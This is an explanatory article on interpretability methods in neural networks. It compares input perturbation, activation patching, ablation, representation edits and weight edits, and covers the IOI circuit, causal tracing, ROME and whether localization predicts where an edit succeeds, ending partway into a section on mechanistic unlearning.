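# Why interventions at different levels of a neural network give different causal explanations

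## What does it mean to intervene at one level of a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. Nobody writes down the rules the trained network uses to reach an answer, so researchers try to explain its behaviour by changing something and watching the output. They can change the input, the activations (the intermediate values the network calculates from that input), a direction in the space in which the activations lie, or the weights. The level of an intervention is the place where it acts, and these four levels are called input, activation, representation and weights. Experiments at different levels often point to different causes for the same behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the explanation, for example by deleting dangerous knowledge from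 a model.

### From prompt to logits

Much of the evidence comes from language models with the transformer architecture. A transformer cuts a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process as the growth of a running sum, the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. It begins as the token's initial vector, every layer adds its output to it, and the stream does no processing of its own. In the notation that Meng, Bau and colleagues used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the stream at token $i$ after layer $l$ is

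$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network).

An attention head calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds a transformed copy of the relevant vectors to the current stream. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. Only attention heads move information between positions, because an MLP works on one position at a time. So when a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", the stream at "in" contains no information about the tower until a head moves it there. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last token into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another function converts the logits into probabilities.

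The weights are the entries of all the matrices in these steps. They stay the same from prompt to prompt, whereas activations exist for one run only.

To measure an intervention's effect, researchers often use the logit difference, for instance

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{Logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{Logit}(\text{Rome}).$$

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer to measure the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so each component contributes a roughly fixed amount to this difference. In contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference also rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, so an intervention that merely damages the model can look like one that restores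 the right answer.

### Causes, sufficiency and necessity

James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability* (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the interventionist account of causation, on which X is a cause of Y if intervening on X changes Y. To intervene on X, an experimenter sets it from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaves everything else to follow its own rules. The intervention must also affect Y only through X. A drug trial fails this condition if being handed a pill makes patients feel better regardless of what it contains.

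The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such a setting as $do(X = x)$ to distinguish it from observing that X equals x. A low barometer reading predicts a storm because falling air pressure causes both, so $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading})$ exceeds $P(\text{storm})$. Pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm, so $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = P(\text{storm})$.

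The size of a causal effect is the difference between two interventions,

$$Y_{do(X=x),\,B} - Y_{do(X=x'),\,B}$$

where $B$ stands for the background, meaning the values of Y's other causes. If causes combine non-linearly, the same change in X can have a large effect against one background and none against another. Transformers are heavily non-linear, so the subscript is not a formality.

Networks suit this account better than brains or economies because experimenters can read and set every internal value exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a network as a deterministic causal model in which a function, called a mechanism, determines each variable's value from the values of other variables. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, while a soft intervention replaces it with some other function.

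An experiment on a part of the network can establish whether the part's state is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. The state is sufficient if installing it produces the behaviour and necessary if removing it ends the behaviour, and neither property implies the other.

### Input perturbation

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, pair the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which calls for "Paris", with "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". Call the first $x$ and the second $x'$. An input perturbation swaps one for the other:

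$$x \leftarrow x', \qquad \text{effect} = \mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x')$$

Swapping the landmark changes the input for one run, while the weights stay the same and every component follows its usual rule. Activations can change anywhere from the first altered token onwards, so the swap shows that the answer depends on the landmark but not where in the network that dependence arises.

The result depends heavily on the choice of $x'$. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a starting prompt about the Colosseum. An Italian translation varies the language, "The Louvre is in" varies the landmark, and asking for the country instead of the city varies the attribute to recall, so each contrast tests something different. Other input-level methods, such as integrated gradients, score the parts of a single input by their influence on the output. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) point out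 in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that these methods do not examine the activations of internal components.

Meng and colleagues instead corrupted the input by adding random Gaussian noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, scaled to three times the usual spread of such vectors. This obscures "Eiffel Tower" without putting another landmark in its place. The noise can also give later layers inputs unlike any a real prompt would produce.

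### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching needs both prompts and three runs. In the version that Zhang and Nanda describe, the experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activations, runs it on the Colosseum prompt, and then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one component $f$ forced to its stored value:

$$f(x') \leftarrow f(x), \qquad \text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}(x')}{\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}$$

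The result usually lies between 0 (the patch did nothing) and 1 (it fully restored "Paris"). If the logit difference were 4 on the first prompt, −4 on the second and 0 in the patched run, the component would score 0.5. Everything upstream of the component keeps its Colosseum value, and the network recalculates everything downstream as usual. The patch affects only that run because it does not change the weights.

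Patching in this direction, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests sufficiency. The reverse, noising, puts a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run and tests necessity. The two tests can give different results. If a component produces "Paris" only when parts A and B both supply the right signal, restoring A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still wrong, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either part is enough, restoring A alone works, and corrupting A alone does no harm. An experimenter who runs only one direction will therefore miss parts in one of these cases.

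Ablation removes a component's contribution and needs no second prompt. Cirillo and colleagues write its two common forms as

$$f(x) \leftarrow 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(x) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(x)]$$

that is, the experimenter substitutes zero, or the component's average over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. As with patching, the weights stay put and only the current run differs. Zero has no special meaning to the network, and later components may rely on the average as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to averages. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, lists zero ablation separately from both directions of patching, as a measure of component removal for use when no contrasting pair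 of inputs is available.

Ablation can also detect components that patching misses. The answer to both landmark prompts is a city, so a component that only determines that the answer is a city has the same activation in both runs, and patching it from one run into the other has no effect. Ablating it might well stop the model from giving the right answer.

### Representation edits

Concepts need not line up with heads or neurons. One neuron often carries several concepts and one concept spreads over many neurons, as Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. A representation edit therefore acts on a direction in activation space, a unit vector $\hat r$. To remove the direction, the experimenter subtracts however much of the activation $h$ lies along it:

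$$h' = h - \hat r \hat r^\top h$$

Steering instead adds the direction, $h' = h + \alpha \hat r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Swapping replaces the component of $h$ along $\hat r$ with the corresponding component from another run.

Researchers can find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the activations. In iterative nullspace projection, which Millière and Buckner describe, researchers train a linear probe, project out the direction it used, train another probe on what remains, and repeat. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, they might look for a direction that separates French landmarks from Italian ones, remove it during the run, and see whether the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" shrinks. The edit doesn't change anything at right angles to $\hat r$, so the information that the sentence is in English survives if it lies in those directions.

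Experimenters usually apply the edit during a single run, but they can make this particular one permanent. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives both versions. The temporary one applies the projection at every layer and every token position. The lasting one changes each matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - \hat r \hat r^\top W$$

The stream is a sum of the matrices' outputs, so if no matrix can produce anything along $\hat r$, the stream has no component along $\hat r$. Intervening on the representation therefore has the same effect on a given prompt as intervening on the weights, and the two differ only in implementation, at least for this operation.

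### Weight edits

A weight edit changes the parameters themselves, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \Delta\theta$, and so affects every later run of the model. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, is an example with a specific target. They treat one matrix $W$ inside an MLP as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. To insert a fact they choose a key $k_*$ that represents the subject and a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer, then set

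$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying out gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the matrix's output moves by $\Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which is zero only if $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$ is zero or the edit was empty to begin with.

Meng and colleagues illustrate the method with an edit that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. The same operation could make "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome". It leaves the prompt and all other matrices unchanged, but it could also change the response to a request for directions to the tower, or to any other prompt that produces a similar key. Researchers can also remove a component by editing its weights so that it contributes nothing (weight ablation).

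Under the definitions of Geiger and colleagues, these operations are different kinds of intervention. Changing the prompt or patching an activation is a hard intervention because it sets variables to constants. A weight edit is a soft intervention because it replaces one function with another. Removing a direction keeps part of what the old mechanism calculated, and they had to introduce a more general class of intervention to cover such edits.

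### The indirect-object-identification task

Methods are easier to compare on a behaviour that researchers have already analysed in detail. Wang and colleagues analysed indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. The logit difference here is $\mathrm{Logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{Logit}(\text{John})$. Across 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the examples.

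*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) later reported only 79.7% accuracy with the same model. The gap may be due to a stricter test, because it is harder for the right name to beat every other token in the vocabulary than to beat one other name. Wang and colleagues measured an average probability of just 49% for the right name.

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads signal that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the other name to the output. A few negative name movers make the correct name less likely.

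Patching or ablating every head in turn produces a ranked list of "important" heads. Zhang and Nanda tested how stable such a list is by keeping the model, the task and the measure (the probability of the right name) fixed and varying only how they corrupted the second mention of the subject. When they replaced it with the other name, patching identified one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two duplicate-token heads. When they added Gaussian noise instead, patching identified no name movers, two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate-token head. All the heads on both lists belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, although the noise made one helpful head look harmful.

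Zhang and Nanda got these two lists by intervening only on activations. Interventions at different levels produce lists of different kinds of items. Input perturbations rank tokens, patching ranks heads and layers, representation edits pick out directions, and weight edits pick out matrices. To decide whether the word "Eiffel", an MLP in a middle layer and a direction for French landmarks are one cause or three, we need a rule for translating between the lists, which causal abstraction is meant to supply.

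## Why can two sound interventions name different causes?

Two experiments on the same behaviour can both work as intended and still name different causes, because they measure different quantities. Khemais (2026) proved this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, using a model small enough to work through by hand.

### A model with three carriers

The model answers yes if the following score is positive and no if it is negative:

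$$s(x) = 0.5 + c_1(x) + c_2(x) + c_3(x)$$

Each $c_i$ is the contribution of one carrier. Khemais uses "carrier" to mean a fixed direction in the residual stream together with the amount a component writes along it. On input A, every carrier contributes 1, so $s(A) = 3.5$. On input B, every carrier contributes −0.5, so $s(B) = -1$. The correct answer is yes for A and no for B.

Khemais used the model to compare patching with ablation, but a little geometry extends it to every level. Suppose that the residual stream has four coordinates, that each carrier writes only to its own coordinate, that nothing writes to the fourth, and that the score is 0.5 plus the sum of all four. Eight interventions on B then give these results:

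| Intervention while the network processes B | Level | Score | Answer flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole input with A | input | 3.5 | yes |
| Replace one carrier's value with its value on A | activation | 0.5 | yes |
| Set one carrier to zero | activation | −0.5 | no |
| Set one carrier to its average over A and B (0.25) | activation | −0.25 | no |
| Remove one carrier's coordinate from the stream | representation | −0.5 | no |
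| Add 1.2 along the fourth coordinate | representation | 0.2 | yes |
| Project the coordinate out of the carrier's output weights | weights | −0.5 | no |
| Raise the constant from 0.5 to 1.7 | weights | 0.2 | yes |

An experimenter who uses patching will conclude that each carrier controls the answer, but ablation results suggest that none does. Steering can identify a direction in which the network never writes, because any vector that raises the score by more than 1 flips the answer.

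None of the measurements is wrong, but the ablations don't show that the carriers are unimportant. The three carriers produce the "no" together, and zeroing all of them raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Removing only one changes little because the other two are enough to keep the score negative. In real networks, later components may also offset part of the damage (self-repair), but the disagreement doesn't depend on this, since it occurs in the toy model, which has no such mechanism.

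### Contrast and absolute value

The general result covers any network whose score is a constant plus a sum of terms $\beta_i \alpha_i(x)$, where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the amount that carrier $i$ writes on input $x$ and $\beta_i$ is the weight of that amount in the score. Patching carrier $i$ from A into B changes the score on B by

$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)]$$

and ablating the carrier on B changes it by

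$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B).$$

Patching therefore measures how much a carrier's contribution differs between two inputs, while ablation measures its full contribution on one. Neither quantity bounds the other, so a null result from one method does not constrain the result of the other. If a carrier contributes 5 on both inputs, patching it has no effect, but ablating it lowers the score by 5. If a carrier contributes 2 on input A and nothing on input B, ablating it on B has no effect, but patching in its value from A raises the score by 2.

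A successful patch therefore does not identify *the* mechanism of a behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that patching can show that the patched components are sufficient to control the output, but not that they are necessary or the only components that can control it. The toy model has three equally good ways to control the output.

The theorem assumes that removing one carrier leaves the contributions of the others unchanged, but this is false for most transformer components. Khemais therefore looked for the same pattern in small four-layer transformers trained to look up the value that belongs to a key. A marker indicated whether the input token was the key itself or a coded stand-in for it. In one of these networks, patching the output of the first layer's MLP between the two formats recovered a median of 1.043 times the difference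 in logits, a slight overshoot, and flipped the answer 85% of the time. When Khemais instead removed the MLP's contribution by editing its weights, the network still answered 57% of the inputs correctly. The MLP's state was therefore usually sufficient to switch the answer, but necessary on fewer than half of the inputs.

### Level and operation

In that experiment, the patch replaced an activation, while the ablation removed something from the weights, so the interventions differed in both operation and level. For single components, a second result in the same paper rules out the difference in level as the cause of the disagreement.

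Take a component with internal activation $c(x)$ and output matrix $W$, which adds $Wc(x)$ to the residual stream. Let $P$ be the projector onto the direction to remove. An experimenter can apply the removal to the activation or to the matrix, and the component's output is the same:

$$W\big[(I-P)\,c(x)\big] = \big[W(I-P)\big]\,c(x)$$

The network computes $c(x)$ before it uses $W$, so editing $W$ cannot change $c(x)$. Everything downstream then receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs under both edits, as long as the activation edit covers every token position, as the weight edit automatically does. The same argument applies to a projector on the component's output.

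Khemais checked the identity on five trained networks with 400 inputs each. The two routes differed by at most 0.000008 logits, on scores typically between 3.9 and 8.5. When the activation route used a direction estimated from different data, they differed by up to 6.6 logits. Two teams that both "remove the direction" from the same component can therefore disagree substantially just because they estimated it from different data.

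The equivalence has limits. It concerns a single component, and other components can still write along the removed direction unless the experimenter edits their matrices too, as in the proof in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Weight edits in general are also richer than activation edits. *Why Steering Works* (2026) puts both into one form, in which an intervention changes a layer's output from $Wh + b$ to

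$$(W + m_1\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\Delta b)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength. Steering changes only the bias $b$, which is why adding 1.2 to the stream and raising the constant by 1.2 have the same effect in the table. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) usually changes $W$ too, and the resulting shift $\Delta W h$ differs from one activation to the next, whereas a steering vector is the same for all of them. *First-Order Steering* (2026) accordingly treats a steering vector as an approximation to a weight update and derives bounds on the error.

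The level of an intervention is a separate choice from its operation, which may be to replace a state, remove it or add to it. In the toy model, the three ways of removing a carrier's contribution entirely all give −0.5, and both ways of adding 1.2 give 0.2, so the result in these cases depends on the operation and not on the level.

The choice of operation also affects results in larger models. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared replacement with zero ablation on the same components of GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B to separate components that carry task-relevant information from those whose removal merely degrades the calculation. On factual recall, the comparison revealed that both models have an early-layer channel for task-relevant information that standard importance scores had underestimated.

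Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found a milder version of this disagreement in Pythia-410M, a model with 384 attention heads. They varied how often two symbols occurred in a prompt and tracked the model's preference between two answer words. They scored each set of heads on removal, which is how much of this effect disappeared when they zeroed the heads, and on recovery, which is how closely patching reproduced it. Compared with a simpler method that selected equally many heads, selecting for both scores improved recovery by 0.083 to 0.111 in three of four symbol orderings but reduced removal by 0.018 to 0.049, so the best heads for one test were not quite the best for the other.

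Besides zero and average ablation, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists removal by substituting the value from a contrasting input, or the constant that least harms the model's predictions. Substituting the value from a contrasting input is the same operation as patching, so readers can't tell from the word "ablation" in a paper's abstract which quantity the experiment measured.

Some researchers prefer adding (steering) to removing (ablation) for the reason the toy model illustrates. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, rejects ablation because it often gives false negatives. The same information is available at several tokens, so the model can reconstruct a behaviour that the experimenters removed at one of them. Steering avoids this problem but can give false positives, since a push along the toy model's unused fourth coordinate also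 changes its output.

### Inputs and metric

Two patching experiments that use the same operation at the same level can still disagree because they take the replacement value from different inputs. Let C be an input on which every carrier contributes 0.2. Its score is 1.1, so the model answers yes, as it does for A. Patching one carrier from C into B raises the score only from −1 to −0.3, so that carrier no longer seems to control the answer, although it did when the replacement value came from A.

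The measured effect also depends on the metric. Patching one carrier from A into B adds 1.5 to the score, and patching it from B into A subtracts 1.5, so the effect on the score is the same size in both directions. This changes if the experimenter records only the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Patching from A into B then changes the answer, an effect of 1, while patching from B into A lowers the score from 3.5 to 2 and leaves the answer at yes, an effect of 0. The score is a sum, but the answer depends on whether that sum passes a threshold, so one carrier's effect on the answer depends on the state of the other two.

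### Interaction effects

Transformers have non-linear steps between nearly every component and the logits, so the same asymmetry appears even when the metric is a logit difference. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analysed it with the tools of causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes by which it travels. Let $a$ be the original ("clean") prompt and $a'$ the altered ("corrupted") one. $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ are the logit differences on the two prompts, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the logit difference on the clean prompt when component $M$ has its activation from the corrupted one. Denoising, which puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, measures the pure indirect effect:

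$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

Noising, which puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, measures the natural indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

The difference between them is the interaction effect, the share of the component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

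For the yes-or-no metric in the toy model, PIE is 1, NIE is 0 and INT is −1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt contains three different names, so that no name occurs twice. Four heads show how far the two directions can diverge (L9H6 means head 6 of layer 9):

| Head | Role in the circuit | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
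|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L3H0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |

Denoising ranks L9H6 as the second most helpful head, while noising ranks it among the three most harmful. Name movers contribute less when the rest of the circuit already has the clean input. S-inhibition and duplicate-token heads contribute more in that case. They help suppress the repeated name, so restoring one of them has almost no effect while the rest of the network is still processing a prompt without a repeated name.

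Subtracting the interaction does not give the true ranking either. The circuit contains nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass on information about its position. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as information about a head's role instead of trying to remove it.

They also proved a bound on its size:

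$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\;\|\delta_B\|\;\max_{z}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that reaches the same point of the residual stream by other routes. $\Psi$ is the function the rest of the network uses to compute the logit difference from the residual stream at that point. Its second derivative measures curvature, and $z$ ranges over the region the four runs span. If $\Psi$ is linear over this region, with or without an added constant, the interaction is zero however different the prompts are.

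NIE and PIE should therefore rank heads similarly when the two prompts are similar, and they do. On a subject-verb agreement task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, their rank correlation across the heads of GPT-2 small was 0.996. On IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. The correlation was 0.15 for the three-name version in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the task of predicting a year later than a given one.

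Closely matched prompts are not always the better choice, because they also hide parts of the mechanism. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, all four of the circuit's induction heads fall out of the top 26 under noising. One of them, L5H5, ranks second under noising when the corrupted prompt has three different names. With swapped names, both versions of the prompt contain a repeated name, so comparing them cannot reveal the heads that respond to the repetition.

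Artificial test networks may not reveal the problem. Researchers often check their methods on transformers compiled from short programs with a tool called Tracr, because the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction in 99 of 129 such networks, so a method that does well on them has barely been tested on the difficulty found in trained models.

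Interactions between components make groups harder still to judge. On the IOI task, replacing the activations of the circuit's 26 heads with their values from the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the smaller loss from the larger ablation occurred on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads explain this. While the circuit is intact, corrupting them costs 1.44, but once the circuit is gone, corrupting them raises the logit difference by 1.08. Whether those heads help or harm depends on the circuit, and scores for individual heads cannot reveal that. Patching one site at a time generally cannot test whether a head's effect carries over when another head changes, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

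Interactions also limit how far the toy model applies to real networks. Khemais ablated 39 combinations of carriers in the small trained transformers and compared the answers with the additive model's predictions. The predictions were worse when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). In the first 14 combinations, a threshold seemed to separate the cases where the additive model worked from those where it failed, but it did not separate them reliably in the other 25.

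### A test on a pretrained model

A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), makes the same comparison in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model not trained for the purpose. For each of five pairs of IOI prompts, Khemais searched 364 heads and MLPs for up to six that restored the right answer when patched together, then set the same components to zero on the clean prompt. The effects of the two operations differed by 0.224 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

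These figures don't test the theorem directly, because they concern groups of components and the theorem gives no expected size for the gap. The patches were also applied to the corrupted prompt and the ablations to the clean one, so the prompt differed as well as the operation. The smallest gap is poor evidence of agreement, because it came from the pair on which patching recovered only 67% of the difference between the prompts.

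Khemais calls the overall result mixed. For example, on the prompts about Anna and Mike, patching six heads recovered the whole difference between the two prompts, but 76% of that difference remained when the same heads were set to zero. The model therefore distinguished the prompts largely without these heads, although patching alone would have suggested that they account for the behaviour.

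## Do activation patching and weight edits locate the same parts?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the activation patching result for a fact gave almost no information about which layer was best to edit. A year earlier, Meng and colleagues had used patching to choose the MLP layer that ROME rewrites. They assumed that if patching shows where a network holds a fact, editing the weights there should change it.

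### Causal tracing and ROME

Causal tracing is denoising that uses a noisy copy of the prompt instead of a second prompt. The experimenter runs the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stores every hidden state, then runs it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" less likely. In a third run, the experimenter keeps the noise but restores the stored hidden state at one token and one layer. The indirect effect of that state is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle". Like other denoising experiments, causal tracing tests sufficiency.

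Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this came from the MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

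To test how the early states affect the output, Meng and colleagues restored a state in a low layer while holding the MLP outputs at the same token at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, whereas doing the same with the attention outputs made no comparable difference. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

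They tested this hypothesis with ROME. The key $k_*$ in the ROME formula is the MLP's internal activation at the subject's last token, averaged over texts with different random openings. To find the value $v_*$, they searched for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when that vector replaces the MLP's output at the same token. The search penalized changes to the model's other predictions about the subject. Only the last step, applying the formula, changes weights, so an intervention on activations determines what the weight edit contains.

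The edits inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the inserted one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer inserted the facts just as well, but it left the correct answer more probable on only 40.4% of the prompts about similar subjects.

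Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, and they generalised best at layer 18, close to the peak of the tracing effect. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts. However, both results were averages over many facts, and two averages can peak at similar layers even if the layer where tracing locates a particular fact does not predict where that fact is easiest to edit.

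### Edit success fact by fact

Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing for each fact separately. They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completes correctly from CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues had built to test ROME. For each fact they traced the MLP outputs in windows of five layers and rescaled the effect so that 1 meant full recovery of the original probability. They edited the same fact at nine different layers, including ROME's default, layer 6. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score,

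$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was close to zero at most layers, and at layer 6 it was −0.13. If facts are easiest to edit where tracing locates them, the correlation should be positive. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

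These figures are at least partly explained by ROME's average score being above 96% at every layer except the last, which left hardly any variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But the result also holds for paraphrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, leaving far more for tracing to explain. There the tracing effect explained an additional 2.4 percentage points.

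Hase and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Locating facts by restoring MLP outputs (a test of sufficiency) did not predict where an edit would succeed, and neither did locating them by setting those outputs to zero (a test of necessity).

One possible reason is that inserting a falsehood differs too much from tracing, which restores a truth. So Hase and colleagues designed four more editing tasks, some of them closer to tracing. In tracing reversal, the edit makes the model give the answer it gave on the noisy prompt. Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer, and fact amplification raises it. Fact forcing is closest to tracing, since the edit must make the model give the true answer even though the subject is still noisy. They tried every task with ROME, its successor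 MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table shows how many more percentage points of the variance in the rewrite score the regression explained when it included the tracing effect as well as the layer.

| Editing task | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false fact | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
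| Tracing reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Fact forcing with fine-tuning was the only partial success, with a statistically significant effect. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy input, because changing the target answer or the direction of the edit had made little difference in the other tasks. Even here, the choice of layer explained 63% to 70% of the variance, and always editing an early or middle layer would still have worked better than following the tracing result.

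Their explanation is that tracing shows where the network carries information about a fact during a run, while the success of an edit depends on where a change can override that information. The residual stream is a running sum, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others write. ROME is well suited to this because it optimises $v_*$ for the output it produces. That makes it more like steering than replacing a state, and in the toy model steering worked even along a coordinate the network never writes to. A rank-one edit might even act through a dormant pathway, which is inactive on ordinary inputs.

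Hase and colleagues refuted only the idea that tracing a particular fact tells an editor which layer to change. This does limited damage to the account given by Meng and colleagues, who conjectured that any middle layer can store any fact. If that is right, the choice among those layers should not matter much. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with showing the importance of MLPs at the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average.

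Both studies used models that are small by present standards and looked mainly at changing one short fact at a time. Researchers have since studied removing knowledge as well as inserting it, and have asked whether a better localisation method would help.

### Editing the lookup instead of the output

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that localisation can help with editing if it finds the right stage of recall. In their account, some MLPs look up a fact and add it to the residual stream, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that score components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to pick out components from the extraction stage. Editing these can change the answer to one form of question but leave the original fact in the stream, so the model may still give the original answer to a different form of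 question.

They located the lookup stage in two ways. For a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained probes on each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For CounterFact, they first identified the components that write the answer directly to the logits. They then found the MLPs that contribute most through those components by using path patching, which alters the signal along a single route between two components. They fine-tuned only the selected parts, and kept the number of parameters the same whether they had selected the parts by lookup, by tracing or at random. The models were Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

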